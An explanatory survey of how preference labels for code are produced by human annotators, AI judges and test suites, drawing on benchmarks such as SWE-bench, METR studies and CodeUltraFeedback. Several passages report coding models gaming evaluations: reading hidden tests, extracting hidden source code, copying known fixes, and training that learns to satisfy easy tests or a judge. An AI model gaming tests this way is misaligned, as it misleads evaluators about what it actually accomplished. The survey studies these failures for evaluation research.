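*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check code against specific rules. Coding agents had to complete 20 software projects, mostly in C++, and the researchers checked whether the code passed tests and followed each project's instructions. Scripts enforced the mechanical rules, such as a ban on certain standard library headers. The AI judge handled rules that require some understanding of the program, such as one against keeping a bookstore system's main data permanently in memory. A program that breaks this rule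 might still pass every test.

The judge's yes-or-no verdicts on such rules matched the majority vote of several human annotators 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The text omits the number of verdicts and the judge's name. Both figures could come from as few as 27 verdicts, with 23 in agreement, which would give a 95% confidence interval for agreement of roughly 67% to 94%.

The two figures also imply that almost all the disagreements went in the same direction. They are consistent only if chance agreement was about 49%, and chance agreement can fall below 50% only if one side found violations in more than half of the cases and the other in fewer than half. With disagreement on just 14.8% of cases, this leaves almost no room for disagreements that cancel out. The judge was therefore consistently stricter or more lenient than the annotators, though it isn't clear from the figures which.

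### Giving the judge evidence

When the question is narrow enough, a developer can give the judge most of the answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) compared tools that look for security flaws, using 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities. The judge, GPT-5.4, was given the official description of each vulnerability, the programmers' note about the fix and the fix itself, and only had to decide whether a tool's finding described the same flaw. The tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from a different model family. The researchers then manually checked every match the judge reported.

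One of the functions, which handled logins, returned the same error for an unknown user as for a wrong password, so that attackers couldn't learn which accounts existed. But it scrambled the password only when the account existed, and the extra work could reveal the account by slowing the reply. A judge given the official description of this timing leak only has to compare the report with it, while a judge without that evidence would have to find the leak itself before it could recognise a correct report.

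The resulting label applies only to the question that the judge received. When Liu and Böhme read the first finding that their own tool reported for each function, 23 matched the known flaw and 27 didn't. But they confirmed by hand that 14 of those 27 described other vulnerabilities, so treating every non-match as a false alarm would have mislabelled those 14. Comparing a program with a reference solution has a similar limit, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference. And a judge that writes its own reference solution, as the prompt in *Bias in the Loop* requires, may compare both programs with a wrong answer if it can't solve the problem.

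Evidence from running the code helped most of the AI judges in BigCodeArena. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of unwanted actions by coding agents, uses direct checks for seven of its eleven measures. These checks parse the code or compare the files before and after the agent's work, which can show, for example, whether the agent deleted a file it was supposed to leave alone. The other four measures rely on an AI judge that reads a log of what the agent did.

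One of those four is whether the agent read the files it needed. The judge checks the whole log against a list and reports a fault if the agent skipped a listed file or unnecessarily opened an unlisted one. An agent that read everything it needed plus one irrelevant file therefore gets the same label as an agent that read nothing. This measure of whether agents read dependencies correctly has the study's highest failure rate, up to 98.5%. A script could list the files the agent opened and skipped, which would separate the two faults and leave the judge to decide only whether each extra file was relevant.

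## When are program tests a better source of labels than people or AI judges?

Program tests are a better source of labels than people or AI judges when the request settles what the program should do and the tests check exactly that. A test can record what a function returns for a given input, and a script can record which files an agent opened. Neither result depends on how convincing the code looks or where it appears in a prompt. In practice, though, tests often miss part of what was requested or check for things the request didn't ask for.

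Test errors also affect the measured accuracy of human and AI judges, because many accuracy figures for code use test results as the reference answer. If the tests mislabel 5% of the pairs in a benchmark, a judge that never made a mistake would score 95%.

### From a test run to a label

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved bug reports and feature requests in twelve open-source Python projects, uses two sets of tests for each problem. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the change, which checks that the change fixes the bug or adds the requested feature. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that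 the model receives the report and the code but not the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes.

If neither program in a pair passes every test, a developer can record a tie or compare the shares of tests passed, though a small lead may mean little. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) recorded a preference only if one program passed more than 80% of the tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. It left out programs that passed no tests, because many had only a small syntax error or a missing package. With 16 tests, a program that passes 13 would be preferred to one that passes six, although neither passes every test.

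### A function that passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. Program A returns true whenever the year is divisible by four. Program B also applies the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024, and A passes all three, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. More tests may not reveal the fault unless one of them uses a year such as 1900, because A is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099.

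A and B tie on the three original tests. The label can even favour the wrong program if the tests require something the user never asked for. Suppose one test calls a helper function named "divides_by", which the test's author had used in their own solution. If A happens to contain a helper with that name and B doesn't, A passes every test, B fails, and the execution label goes to A.

For a pair with one correct and one faulty program, let a be the probability that the tests accept the faulty program and r the probability that they reject the correct one. If these errors are independent, the possible outcomes are:

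- right label: (1 − a)(1 − r)
- reversed label: ar
- tie: everything else

If both error rates are 10% and the tests' errors are independent, 81% of the labels are right, 1% are reversed and 18% are ties. The labels are less reliable if the faulty programs come from a model that has learned to pass those particular tests, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing only two easy tests.

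### How often the standard tests are faulty

One way to find weak tests is to add more and see which programs that ​passed before now fail. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short tasks that Jin and Chen used, have extended versions with additional tests. Zeng and colleagues list scores for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that drop from 92.7% to 87.2% on HumanEval and from 87.6% to 72.2% on MBPP when the extended versions are used. If both versions cover the same problems, about 6% of the programs that passed the original HumanEval tests failed the extended ones, as did about 18% on MBPP. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so some of these programs may have been correct.

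OpenAI looked for the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it had selected from SWE-bench in 2024. Three expert engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates so OpenAI could remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

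They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the problem description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. One problem came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the description, so a valid solution with a different name fails with an import error. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs that the original developers fixed together, but the description covers only one.

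The 59.4% covers only problems that the model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Even if the remaining problems had no faults, 16% would be well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. The audit was also unlikely to find weak tests, which accept wrong programs, because the model would seem to solve those problems every time and they would not enter a sample of frequent failures.

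Tests that are too strict can also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework, might have added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. A preference label based on these tests would favour a model that remembered the official fix over one that wrote an equally good fix of its own.

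OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it published that audit in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, but neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the count omits any faults there.

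In this audit, the engineers named low test coverage, which could let an incomplete fix pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agent process did so in 4.1%. The difference suggests that even agents that can run code may overlook weak tests, although the engineers were generally more inclined to call a task broken.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with open-source maintainers' decisions on whether to merge a patch into the project. After the adjustment for human patches, the average pass rate on the tests was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR asked the maintainers for the main reason for each rejection. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, faults that the two sets of tests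 are supposed to catch. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejections were for functional errors like these.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected good patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem (3.7%). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong for another reason. The maintainers covered only three of the twelve projects, and with just 27 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate reaches about 19%.

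Models can also differ in ways that test pass rates don't measure. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. With execution labels, two patches that pass the tests would tie even if a maintainer would merge only one of them.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail about these differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged none ready to merge. The table shows how common each fault was among the 11 patches that failed the tests and the four that passed.

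| Fault | Failed the tests | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but little evidence about anything else. The reviewers estimated that the four patches would need an average of 26 minutes of repairs, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. Four patches are too few for precise rates, and the reviewers were METR's own staff, who knew that an AI model had written the code.

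Both METR studies gave these models only one attempt, without feedback, so they don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Large shared projects also have stricter standards than much other software. For a short script that one person will run once, missing documentation may not matter, and the test result may be nearly all that's needed to judge the code.

### When a model passes by cheating

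A model can also pass tests without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends mostly on how METR treats such runs.

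| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. They vary partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate greatly. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

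A developer who collects preference labels has the same three options. Suppose one attempt fails honestly and another passes by reading the hidden tests. Counting the pass as a success labels the cheating attempt as better, and a model trained on many such labels could learn to hack its reward. Counting it as a failure makes the pair a tie, and leaving it out discards a pair that may be one of the hardest. The test result doesn't show which passes are honest, so a person or an AI judge has to examine how the model got them.

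Better isolation can prevent some cheating. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes found the original developers' solution online, and METR excluded those runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Removing those histories and blocking internet access would stop models from finding solutions in these ways, but not from exploiting the test software.

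### Tests written by AI models

Most code has no thorough test suite, and writing one takes skilled work. AI models can write tests cheaply, but they often get the expected output wrong. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite 124,006 programming questions and write about 20 tests for each. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a stronger programming model, then wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers deleted every test the solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left.

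The filtering left 87,149 questions with an average of about 16 tests each. The researchers sampled 16 programs per question and applied their rule for comparing pass rates. This produced about 300,000 preference pairs from 46,618 of the questions, without anyone having to choose between two programs. In one comparison, reward models trained on labels from the filtered tests selected better programs than models trained on labels from unfiltered tests.

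However, the filter treats the stronger model's solution as correct. If that solution used program A's rule for leap years, it would fail a correct test for 1900, and the filter would delete the one test that could expose the mistake. The filter would also keep a test that wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Models often make the same mistakes, so using a second model removes only some of these errors.

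Another option is to generate many tests and score each program by how many it passes. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called CodeRM-8B to write tests. For its training data, they kept tests that a known correct solution passed and removed those that wrong solutions from a weaker model also passed. They then compared three test writers on programs that Llama 3.1 8B had written for HumanEval Plus, the extended version of HumanEval. Each of their "tests" is a small group of inputs and expected outputs, and a program passes only if it gets the whole group right.

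| Test writer | Wrong programs accepted, 1 test | Wrong programs accepted, 100 tests | Correct programs rejected, 1 test | Correct programs rejected, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.1% | 17.2% | 34.5% | 26.0% |
| CodeRM-8B | 11.2% | 16.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |

Individual AI-written tests rejected correct programs far more often than they accepted wrong ones. Requiring a program to pass every test, as SWE-bench does, would therefore be a mistake here. If each of CodeRM-8B's tests independently rejected a correct program 38.6% of the time, the program would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten tests. Ma and colleagues instead favoured the program that passed the most tests.

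Voting reduced false rejections for all three test writers but increased false acceptances, possibly because voting treats a correct test of a rare case the same as a mistaken test. If 97 of 100 tests use ordinary years and three use century years such as 1900, program A passes 97%, the same share a correct program would pass if three tests had wrong expected outputs.

Even with these errors, the generated tests were more useful than an AI model that scored programs by reading them. Ma and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from Llama 3 8B and used each method to pick one. On the extended version of MBPP, a random pick was correct 49.2% of the time, compared with 48.4% for ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, and 66.7% for CodeRM-8B's tests. The tests had a much smaller advantage on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems, where they scored 15.2%, compared with 13.1%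 for ArmoRM and 12.0% for a random pick. ArmoRM did not reason at length or specialise in code, so the result doesn't show that AI-written tests would beat the best judges in CodeJudgeBench.

### Combining tests with an AI judge

AI judges can help when several programs pass the same number of tests. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained an open-weight 32-billion-parameter model to fix software and made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems, but it still had to be identified. A second trained model wrote new tests to run alongside each project's existing ones. A third, with 14 billion parameters, acted as an AI judge, using the problem, the agent's work log and the final patch to estimate the probability that the patch was correct.

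Choosing by tests alone solved 43.7% of the problems, and choosing by the AI judge alone solved 42.8%. Together they solved 51.0%. The combined method first kept only the patches with the highest judge scores, then dropped any that did worse than the others on the project's existing tests. For the rest, it added the judge's score to the number of new tests passed:

total = new tests passed + judge's probability that the patch is correct

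Suppose two patches each pass eight tests, with judge scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and a third passes six with a score of 0.95. Adding the judge's score to the number of tests passed gives totals of 8.9, 8.4 and 6.95. Because the judge's score is at most one, it mainly breaks ties and rarely outweighs a test. It has more influence on which patches make the shortlist.

The two methods had different weaknesses. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the highest-ranked correct patches from the highest-ranked incorrect ones, so ties were common. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. The judge's shortlist could remove the incorrect patch before those tests counted, and using it raised the combined result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

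The judge may have relied on the agent's own account of its work. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge that saw only the patch, without the agent's log, its success rate at choosing fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one incorrect attempt, the judge gave most attention to passages in which the agent claimed that the fix worked. However, the log also contains output from code that the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence, so the drop doesn't prove that the judge relied only on the agent's claims. Either way, tests that run the patch independently are useful because the agent's claims can't change their results.

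These percentages depend on the tests that OpenAI later criticised. The combined method got no credit if it chose a valid patch that failed only because a function had a different name. It got no extra credit if it chose the clearer of two working patches, though that is one of the main reasons to involve a judge. The experiment measures how much the judge helps to find patches that pass the official tests, which may be less than its value to someone who has to maintain the code.

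### Properties that tests don't cover

Software can measure some properties that ordinary tests overlook. CodePrefBench's efficiency and security labels came from automatic measurements, and a formatting tool can check many of a project's style rules. A formal proof can establish some mathematical properties for every possible input, not just a sample. Developers can often label these properties without a person or an AI judge.

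No test can establish that an explanation is clear, that a function's name will make sense to the next programmer, or that a change suits the project's plans. A script can check that documentation exists, but METR points out that the quality of documentation is hard to test because it is ordinary prose. When two programs both work, these may be the only differences that matter, so the label has to come from a person or an AI judge that reads the code.

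Tests also can't show whether the request specified what the user needed. If the user had asked only for "leap years", a developer might reasonably have written tests for the Gregorian calendar and marked program A wrong about 1900. But a historian working with Russian records from that year would need the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, so program A would be correct.

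## Does training on AI labels work as well as training on human labels or test results?

Developers collect most preference labels to train models, so the quality of the trained model matters most. The most direct way to compare two kinds of label is to train the same model on each and change nothing else. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries and chatbot answers and found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones. There seems to be no published equivalent for code, although a small or recent experiment may exist. Researchers have instead trained code models on AI labels, test results or both, but their studies usually differ in which model they train and how they measure success.

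### One model, two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues used existing datasets of paired answers in which people had picked the better answer in each pair. Some pairs were summaries of Reddit posts, and the rest were chatbot answers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers had PaLM 2 Large judge the same pairs without showing it the human choices. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators judged the results.

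| Task | AI labels that agreed with human labels | Result with AI labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers | 69.1% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless answers | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

The results for summaries and helpful answers are the percentage of comparisons in which evaluators preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The results for harmless answers are the percentage that evaluators considered harmless, which was 64% before training. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split.

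The harmlessness result shows that agreement with human labels can be a poor guide to how well training will work. The AI labels differed from the human ones on more than a quarter of the pairs, yet they produced the more harmless model. But a model that refused every awkward request would also score well on this measure, so the 88% score doesn't show that the answers were more useful.

The 78.0% agreement on summaries probably overstates how well the judge matches human labels. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 73–77% agreement between people on the same collection, but they measured the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, and those pairs are likely to be easier.

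The same result may not hold for code, for two reasons. First, human preference is a reasonable measure of a short summary's quality because anyone can check the summary against the original post. With programs, human approval can rise while correctness hardly changes, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained a model on two easy tests. Second, PaLM 2 judged summaries fairly well, but the AI judges of 2024 picked the correct program in CodePrefBench only 50–69% of the time.

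### How many wrong labels training can absorb

In a follow-up experiment on summaries, Lee and colleagues replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was no bigger than the model being trained. Its labels matched the human labels only 62.7% of the time. Evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% when the large judge supplied the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In another of their tests, however, the model trained on labels closer to the human ones won significantly more often.

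Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 55% of the time, and that a labeller reverses a share ε of these choices at random. The recorded preference for A is then

(1 − ε) × 0.55 + ε × 0.45 = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε) × 0.05

If ε is 20%, the recorded preference is 53%. A still leads, but by three points above an even split instead of five. With n labels, a share near 50% typically varies by about 0.5/√n through chance alone. A five-point lead is twice that size with 400 labels, while a three-point lead takes about 1,111. When preferences are nearly even, random reversals therefore multiply the number of labels needed by about

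1/(1 − 2ε)²

If 10% of labels are reversed, it takes 1.6 times as many to measure the share of people who prefer one answer with the same precision. It takes 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The increase is larger when preferences are lopsided. If 95% of people prefer answer A, measuring that share with 20% of labels reversed takes about ten times as many labels, although a few labels are enough to show that most people prefer A, with or without reversals.

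If AI judges made only random errors, their low price could make up for a very high error rate. In CodePrefBench, a label from Llama 3.1 405B cost about a hundredth as much as a majority label from three developers, so the same budget would buy about a hundred times as many AI labels. For nearly even preferences, that many labels would make up for random reversals of 45% of them, even if the developers never made a mistake.

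More labels would not make up for a shared bias, though, and training can worsen its effects. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of pairs but always pick the wrong program when that program has more comments. The model in training would then learn to write more comments, including in programs that don't work, so the judge may be wrong on far more than 20% of the new pairs.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. Random reversals of labels count as bias because they pull preferences towards 50%, for example from 55% to 53%. A bias towards code with comments can have a greater effect, turning a minority preference into a majority one. The definition also treats human preference as the target, so if most people approve a faulty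 program, a judge that correctly rejects it counts as biased.

### AI labels for programs that are expensive to run

AI labels have a practical advantage when testing every program isn't feasible. *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs* (Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues, 2024) studied Python scripts that download an AI model from the Hugging Face website and run it. Each script has to call the right API, the interface through which one program uses another. Running thousands of these scripts during training would have taken too much computing power.

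The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a model with 780 million parameters, on example scripts. The model then wrote two scripts for each instruction, and GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each script, such as whether it had the correct imports and no undefined variables. The researchers used the number of "yes" answers to choose the preferred script, then trained a reward model on these labels to guide reinforcement learning.

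The share of scripts that ran without an error rose from 23.4% to 27.9%. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same collection without AI feedback reached 26.9%. The share with the correct API call rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, so training on AI labels seems to have reduced errors more than it improved the choice of API.

Dutta and colleagues measured the gain by running the finished scripts, so the measurement doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's judgments. But a script can run and do the wrong thing, and more than 70% still failed to run. An ordinary code checker could also have detected syntax errors and undefined variables at almost no cost, so part of the gain may not have required an AI judge. They did not train a model on human labels for comparison.

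### Training for readability and style

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and Sahraoui (2024) used AI labels mainly for qualities that tests don't measure. They assigned each of 10,000 programming instructions to one of five qualities: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, or coding style. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 14 answered each instruction, and GPT-3.5 rated the 40,000 answers from one to five on the assigned quality.

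The rating instructions may also have introduced a bias. The readability scale is largely about comments and documentation, which must be comprehensive to earn the top mark. In one example, GPT-3.5 called a program clear but gave it only two points because it had few comments. The experts in the Darmstadt study disagreed more about commenting than about any other property, so many developers might have rated that program higher.

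Weyssow and colleagues then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 96,000 answers written by GPT-4, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. For each of 9,500 instructions, they paired the answer that GPT-3.5 had rated highest with the one it had rated lowest. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but calculates an answer's score from the model itself:

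r(A) = β × log(probability of A now / probability of A before DPO)

The constant β sets how strongly the score responds to changes in probability. Fitting the formula to the labels makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. A bias in the labels therefore passes directly into the model that writes the code.

The researchers held back 500 instructions as a benchmark called CODAL-Bench. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo each rated the model's answers from one to ten, comparing them with reference answers. The table shows the ratings with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as references, and the share of HumanEval problems the model solved on its first attempt.

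| Training | GPT-3.5's rating | GPT-4 Turbo's rating | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| AI preference labels | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| GPT-4's answers, then AI preference labels | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

After the model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers, further training on AI preference labels (DPO) raised the rating GPT-3.5 gave it by 1.25 points, but the rating from GPT-4 Turbo rose by only 0.01. The share of HumanEval problems it solved fell by eight percentage points, or about 13 of the 164. It still solved more problems than the original model, but Weyssow and colleagues credit that mostly to the fine-tuning. They suggest that DPO helped less because its labels were based on the five qualities rather than on whether the code worked.

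### When the same judge labels and evaluates

GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels in this experiment and also gave the result its most favourable rating, which is circular. If GPT-3.5 overrates programs with many comments, training on its labels will produce more comments and raise its ratings, whether or not the programs have improved.

Using a different judge can expose the problem, but that judge may also be biased. Training on GPT-4's answers raised the ratings given by GPT-4 Turbo by 1.12 points and those given by GPT-3.5 by only 0.37. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured answers that resembled its own. However, this training also produced the largest gain on HumanEval, so the higher ratings may instead reflect better code.

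Weyssow and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with human ones. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) did, for 200 CODAL-Bench problems, in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*. They counted a judge as agreeing with the human annotator if the two ratings were close enough, and calculated Cohen's kappa for three definitions of "close enough".

| Largest difference allowed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
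|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 points | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 1 point | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Allowing a three-point difference on a ten-point scale is generous, because two people who picked ratings at random would be that close 58% of the time. They would be within one point 28% of the time. If 28% is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.38 means it came within one point of the annotator on only about 56% of the problems. On the rest, they differed by at least two points, more than the whole gain that GPT-3.5 reported from its own labels.

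Averaging over 500 answers removes much of the random error in individual ratings, so a gain of 1.25 points could still be real. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that the judge applies to every answer. Researchers could test for such a preference by having people rate answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the judge's ratings rise much more than theirs, the model has probably learned to suit the judge. Sivapiran and Uddin's check doesn't include this comparison. It also has only one set of human ratings, so it can't show how closely two people would agree.

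Sivapiran and Uddin's CODAL-Bench scores also conflict with the original scores from Weyssow and colleagues, although both studies used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The untrained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct scored 5.46 or 6.00 in the original study, depending on the reference answers, but 0.60 in Sivapiran and Uddin's. It solved almost the same share of HumanEval problems in both studies (38% and 39%). Sivapiran and Uddin define the ratings as running from one to ten, so an average below one must include zeros, perhaps for unusable answers. One of their headline results, a 75% improvement for the base version of CodeLlama, is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84, which could mean that more answers were usable, with little change in their style.

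### Training on test results

Tests can supply the reward during training without anyone labelling a pair. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models this way on CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems. The model had up to three attempts at each problem, and received the error messages whenever its program failed a set of public tests. The reward was 1 if its last program passed both the public tests and a second, hidden set, and −1 if it failed any test, with a small penalty for attempts that contained no valid code. Because the model never saw the hidden tests, it couldn't earn the reward just by copying expected outputs from the error messages.

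After training, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 40.1% of new contest problems, up from 27.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.0%, up from 10.5%. The larger model also improved from 75.0% to 80.4% on the extended version of HumanEval, so the gain extended beyond contest problems. Fine-tuning on successful attempts had almost no effect, leaving the larger model at 27.2% and the smaller at 10.0% on the contest problems.

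Much of the gain came from better use of error messages. When the smaller model had to write three separate programs without feedback, training lowered its success rate from 11.8% to 9.7%. The trained models also repaired far fewer programs when Gehring and colleagues replaced the error messages with ones from unrelated problems.

These gains look much larger than those from AI labels, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Gehring and colleagues used newer and mostly larger models and tested every new program during training, whereas Weyssow and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. *RLEF* also used tests for both the reward and the final score, so the score wouldn't have dropped if the programs had become harder to read.

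Sivapiran and Uddin's experiment is closer to *CodeUltraFeedback* because it also used DPO, though its labels came from running the programs. Each of five models wrote several programs for the same instruction, and the researchers paired one that passed with one that failed. They fine-tuned each model on the passing programs before applying DPO to the pairs. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved by the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

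| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.2% |

Only one instruction-tuned model finished above its starting score, by about one point. Among the base models, only Llama 3 8B gained much. It rose from 37.2% to 53.0%, though fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 47.0%. Of the other four base models, two gained less than two points and two got worse. Training on execution labels therefore doesn't guarantee a better model, even when the goal is working code.

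Results for CodeLlama 7B allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of label. DPO with GPT-3.5's labels raised its HumanEval score from 37.9% to 42.3%, while fine-tuning and DPO with execution labels lowered it from 39.0% to 37.2%. The AI labels gave the better result even though they weren't meant to measure correctness, but this may be due to better examples rather than better labels. The answers in *CodeUltraFeedback* came from 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the programs with execution labels came from CodeLlama itself.

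A fair test would have developers, an AI judge and a test suite label the same pairs of programs. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of labels, then score all three copies with new tests and blind comparisons by other developers. Liu and colleagues collected such labels for CodePrefBench, but used them to compare judges, not to train a model that writes code. They estimate that having three developers label a pair costs $6.10 at minimum wage, so labelling 9,500 pairs would cost about $58,000. This may be one reason why such an experiment is hard to find.

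### Requiring tests and an AI judge to agree

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correct Patches*, used both test results and AI ratings to train a model that explains and repairs faulty C++ programs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training answers, each with feedback and a corrected program. The researchers accepted an answer only if the program passed every test and GPT-4 rated the feedback at least four out of five on average across seven criteria, such as completeness and conciseness. They then made 6,284 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected answer.

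One study trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and with its own variant, DPO-F+, which adds a score from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs to give clear wins more influence than narrow ones. Then 200 developers repeatedly chose between feedback from the original model and the two trained versions.

| Model | Developers' choices | Programs correct on first attempt | GPT-4's average rating |
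|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 8.4% | 3.09 |
| DPO | 23.1% | 10.9% | 3.18 |
| DPO-F+ | 54.3% | 14.2% | 3.79 |

GPT-4 both labelled the training data for DPO-F+ and rated the resulting feedback, but the developers' choices and the tests support its ratings, so the improvement was not just a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Ordinary DPO was trained on the same pairs, yet developers chose its feedback hardly more often than the untrained model's. A disappointing result from AI labels may therefore be due to the training method.

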